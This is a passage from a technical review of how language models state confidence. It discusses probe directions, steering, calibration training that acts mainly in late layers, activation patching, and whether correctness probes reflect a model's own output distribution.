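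Miao and Ungar argue that models are overconfident because they fail to use information they already have. In support, they report that the direction from which a probe reads accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The probes do show that the information is there, but the angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. If $u$ and $v$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the two readings is

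$$r = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

Two directions at right angles can therefore give strongly correlated readings when the activations are correlated. The angle also depends on how researchers find the directions. When Miao and Ungar compared average states instead of probe weights, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", although the model gave its rating before it started solving the problem.

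In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one and selected the cases where this sharply lowered its tendency to state high confidence. They then traced which components caused the difference. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the main components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three datasets.

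Steering ten of these components lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But the method makes the same adjustment for every question, so it mainly corrects the general level of confidence. For Llama, the steering strength with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, worse than the 0.146 at a weaker setting, so some of the final gain in calibration came with poorer separation of right answers from wrong ones.

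### Where training changes the network

Calibration training seems to act mostly on the last steps between the model's internal state and the number it writes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same reward as RLCR, which lowered its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. Compared with the original model, its probabilities had changed a lot at the position where it writes its confidence, but hardly at all in the reasoning before it.

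To see which layers were responsible, the researchers used a logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the state at an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. The original model ended with most of the probability on high confidence values for both right and wrong answers. In the trained model, the late layers shifted probability towards low confidence values when the answer was wrong.

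They also measured how much training changed the overall pattern of internal states. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs, and equals 1 when the arrangements match. Between the models before and after training on stated confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. Training the model to insert a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable changed the internal states of the late layers considerably, although the two kinds of training altered the weights by similar amounts and in similar places.

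The late layers therefore produce different confidence values after training but keep much the same general organisation. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpens a signal the model already had. This is plausible, but CKA could miss a change confined to a few directions, and one direction might be enough to encode confidence.

If this holds more widely, it could help explain why Steyvers and colleagues found little transfer between stating a number and choosing between two questions.

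*ConfTuner*'s effect also appears to be limited to the final stated confidence. In Xi and colleagues' comparison, about 22% of responses included a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. For the *ConfTuner* model, the two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points in 28% of these responses, compared with 0.5% for the original model. Its loss trains only the final number, so nothing in the training pushed the earlier one to match. Probe training changed both numbers together, and only 0.1% of its responses had such a gap.

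Cacioli's patching experiments also point to the position where the model writes its confidence. Copying activations there carried over about 90% of the effect in either direction and left 83% of answers unchanged, while copying them in the middle of the question had no effect. Cacioli calls overconfidence a "routing problem", meaning that the network contains information about correctness but this information doesn't reach the written number. The effect grew steadily with depth, but that alone is weak evidence that training acts in late layers, because a state copied just before the output almost always has more influence than one copied earlier.

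The information is often easiest to extract before the last layers. *Future Confidence Distillation* found that probes were best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse towards the end of the network. Xi and colleagues' probes likewise worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through. Late layers may need training to preserve this information, since they are normally used to choose the next word.

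### Internal information about correctness

A trained report can depend on a model's internal state and still not describe its output distribution. The probes that Xi and colleagues, Cacioli, and Miao and Ungar used as targets were all trained on whether answers were right or wrong. In the Sydney example, a well-calibrated probe would output 0.20 from the model's activations, and training on that target would teach the model to state 20% instead of the faithful 35%. Changing those activations could change the stated number, as it did when researchers altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal states after fine-tuning, but the report still wouldn't be faithful.

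On 13.4% of questions in Xi and colleagues' results, the probe's score was far above the share of samples that gave the same answer. That share was on average 0.38 lower than the model's accuracy, while the probe's score stayed close to the accuracy. The model trained on probe scores followed the probe on these questions, which made its confidence more accurate but moved it further from that share.

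The sampled frequencies were also an imperfect measure of the output distribution. The researchers drew the training samples at temperature 1.5 but tested the models at 0.6, where answers usually vary less. Even a model that learned the frequencies perfectly would have described a different distribution from the one that produced its test answers.

Correctness probes can also follow the output distribution even when the model's answer is wrong. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four option orders, the probe's average score was 0.67, whereas an ideal predictor of correctness would have scored these answers near zero. The model's consistency seems to have raised the probe's scores, and the models trained on those scores didn't detect these errors.

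This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained predictions follow accuracy on familiar questions and how concentrated the model's answers are on unfamiliar ones. When they read the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still followed concentration but mostly stopped following accuracy. The network computes its output probabilities only at the end, so this earlier prediction can't simply be a copy of them. The predictions also began to follow concentration earlier in training than they began to follow accuracy.

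Training on correctness may therefore teach a model to use a signal related to its output distribution, even though the training target doesn't include one. The comparison between the middle and the end of the network is imperfect, because a prediction read halfway through can benefit only from training in the earlier layers, and tracking accuracy might just need more layers. Yax and colleagues also read the prediction from an added output, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same signal would affect a number that the model writes.
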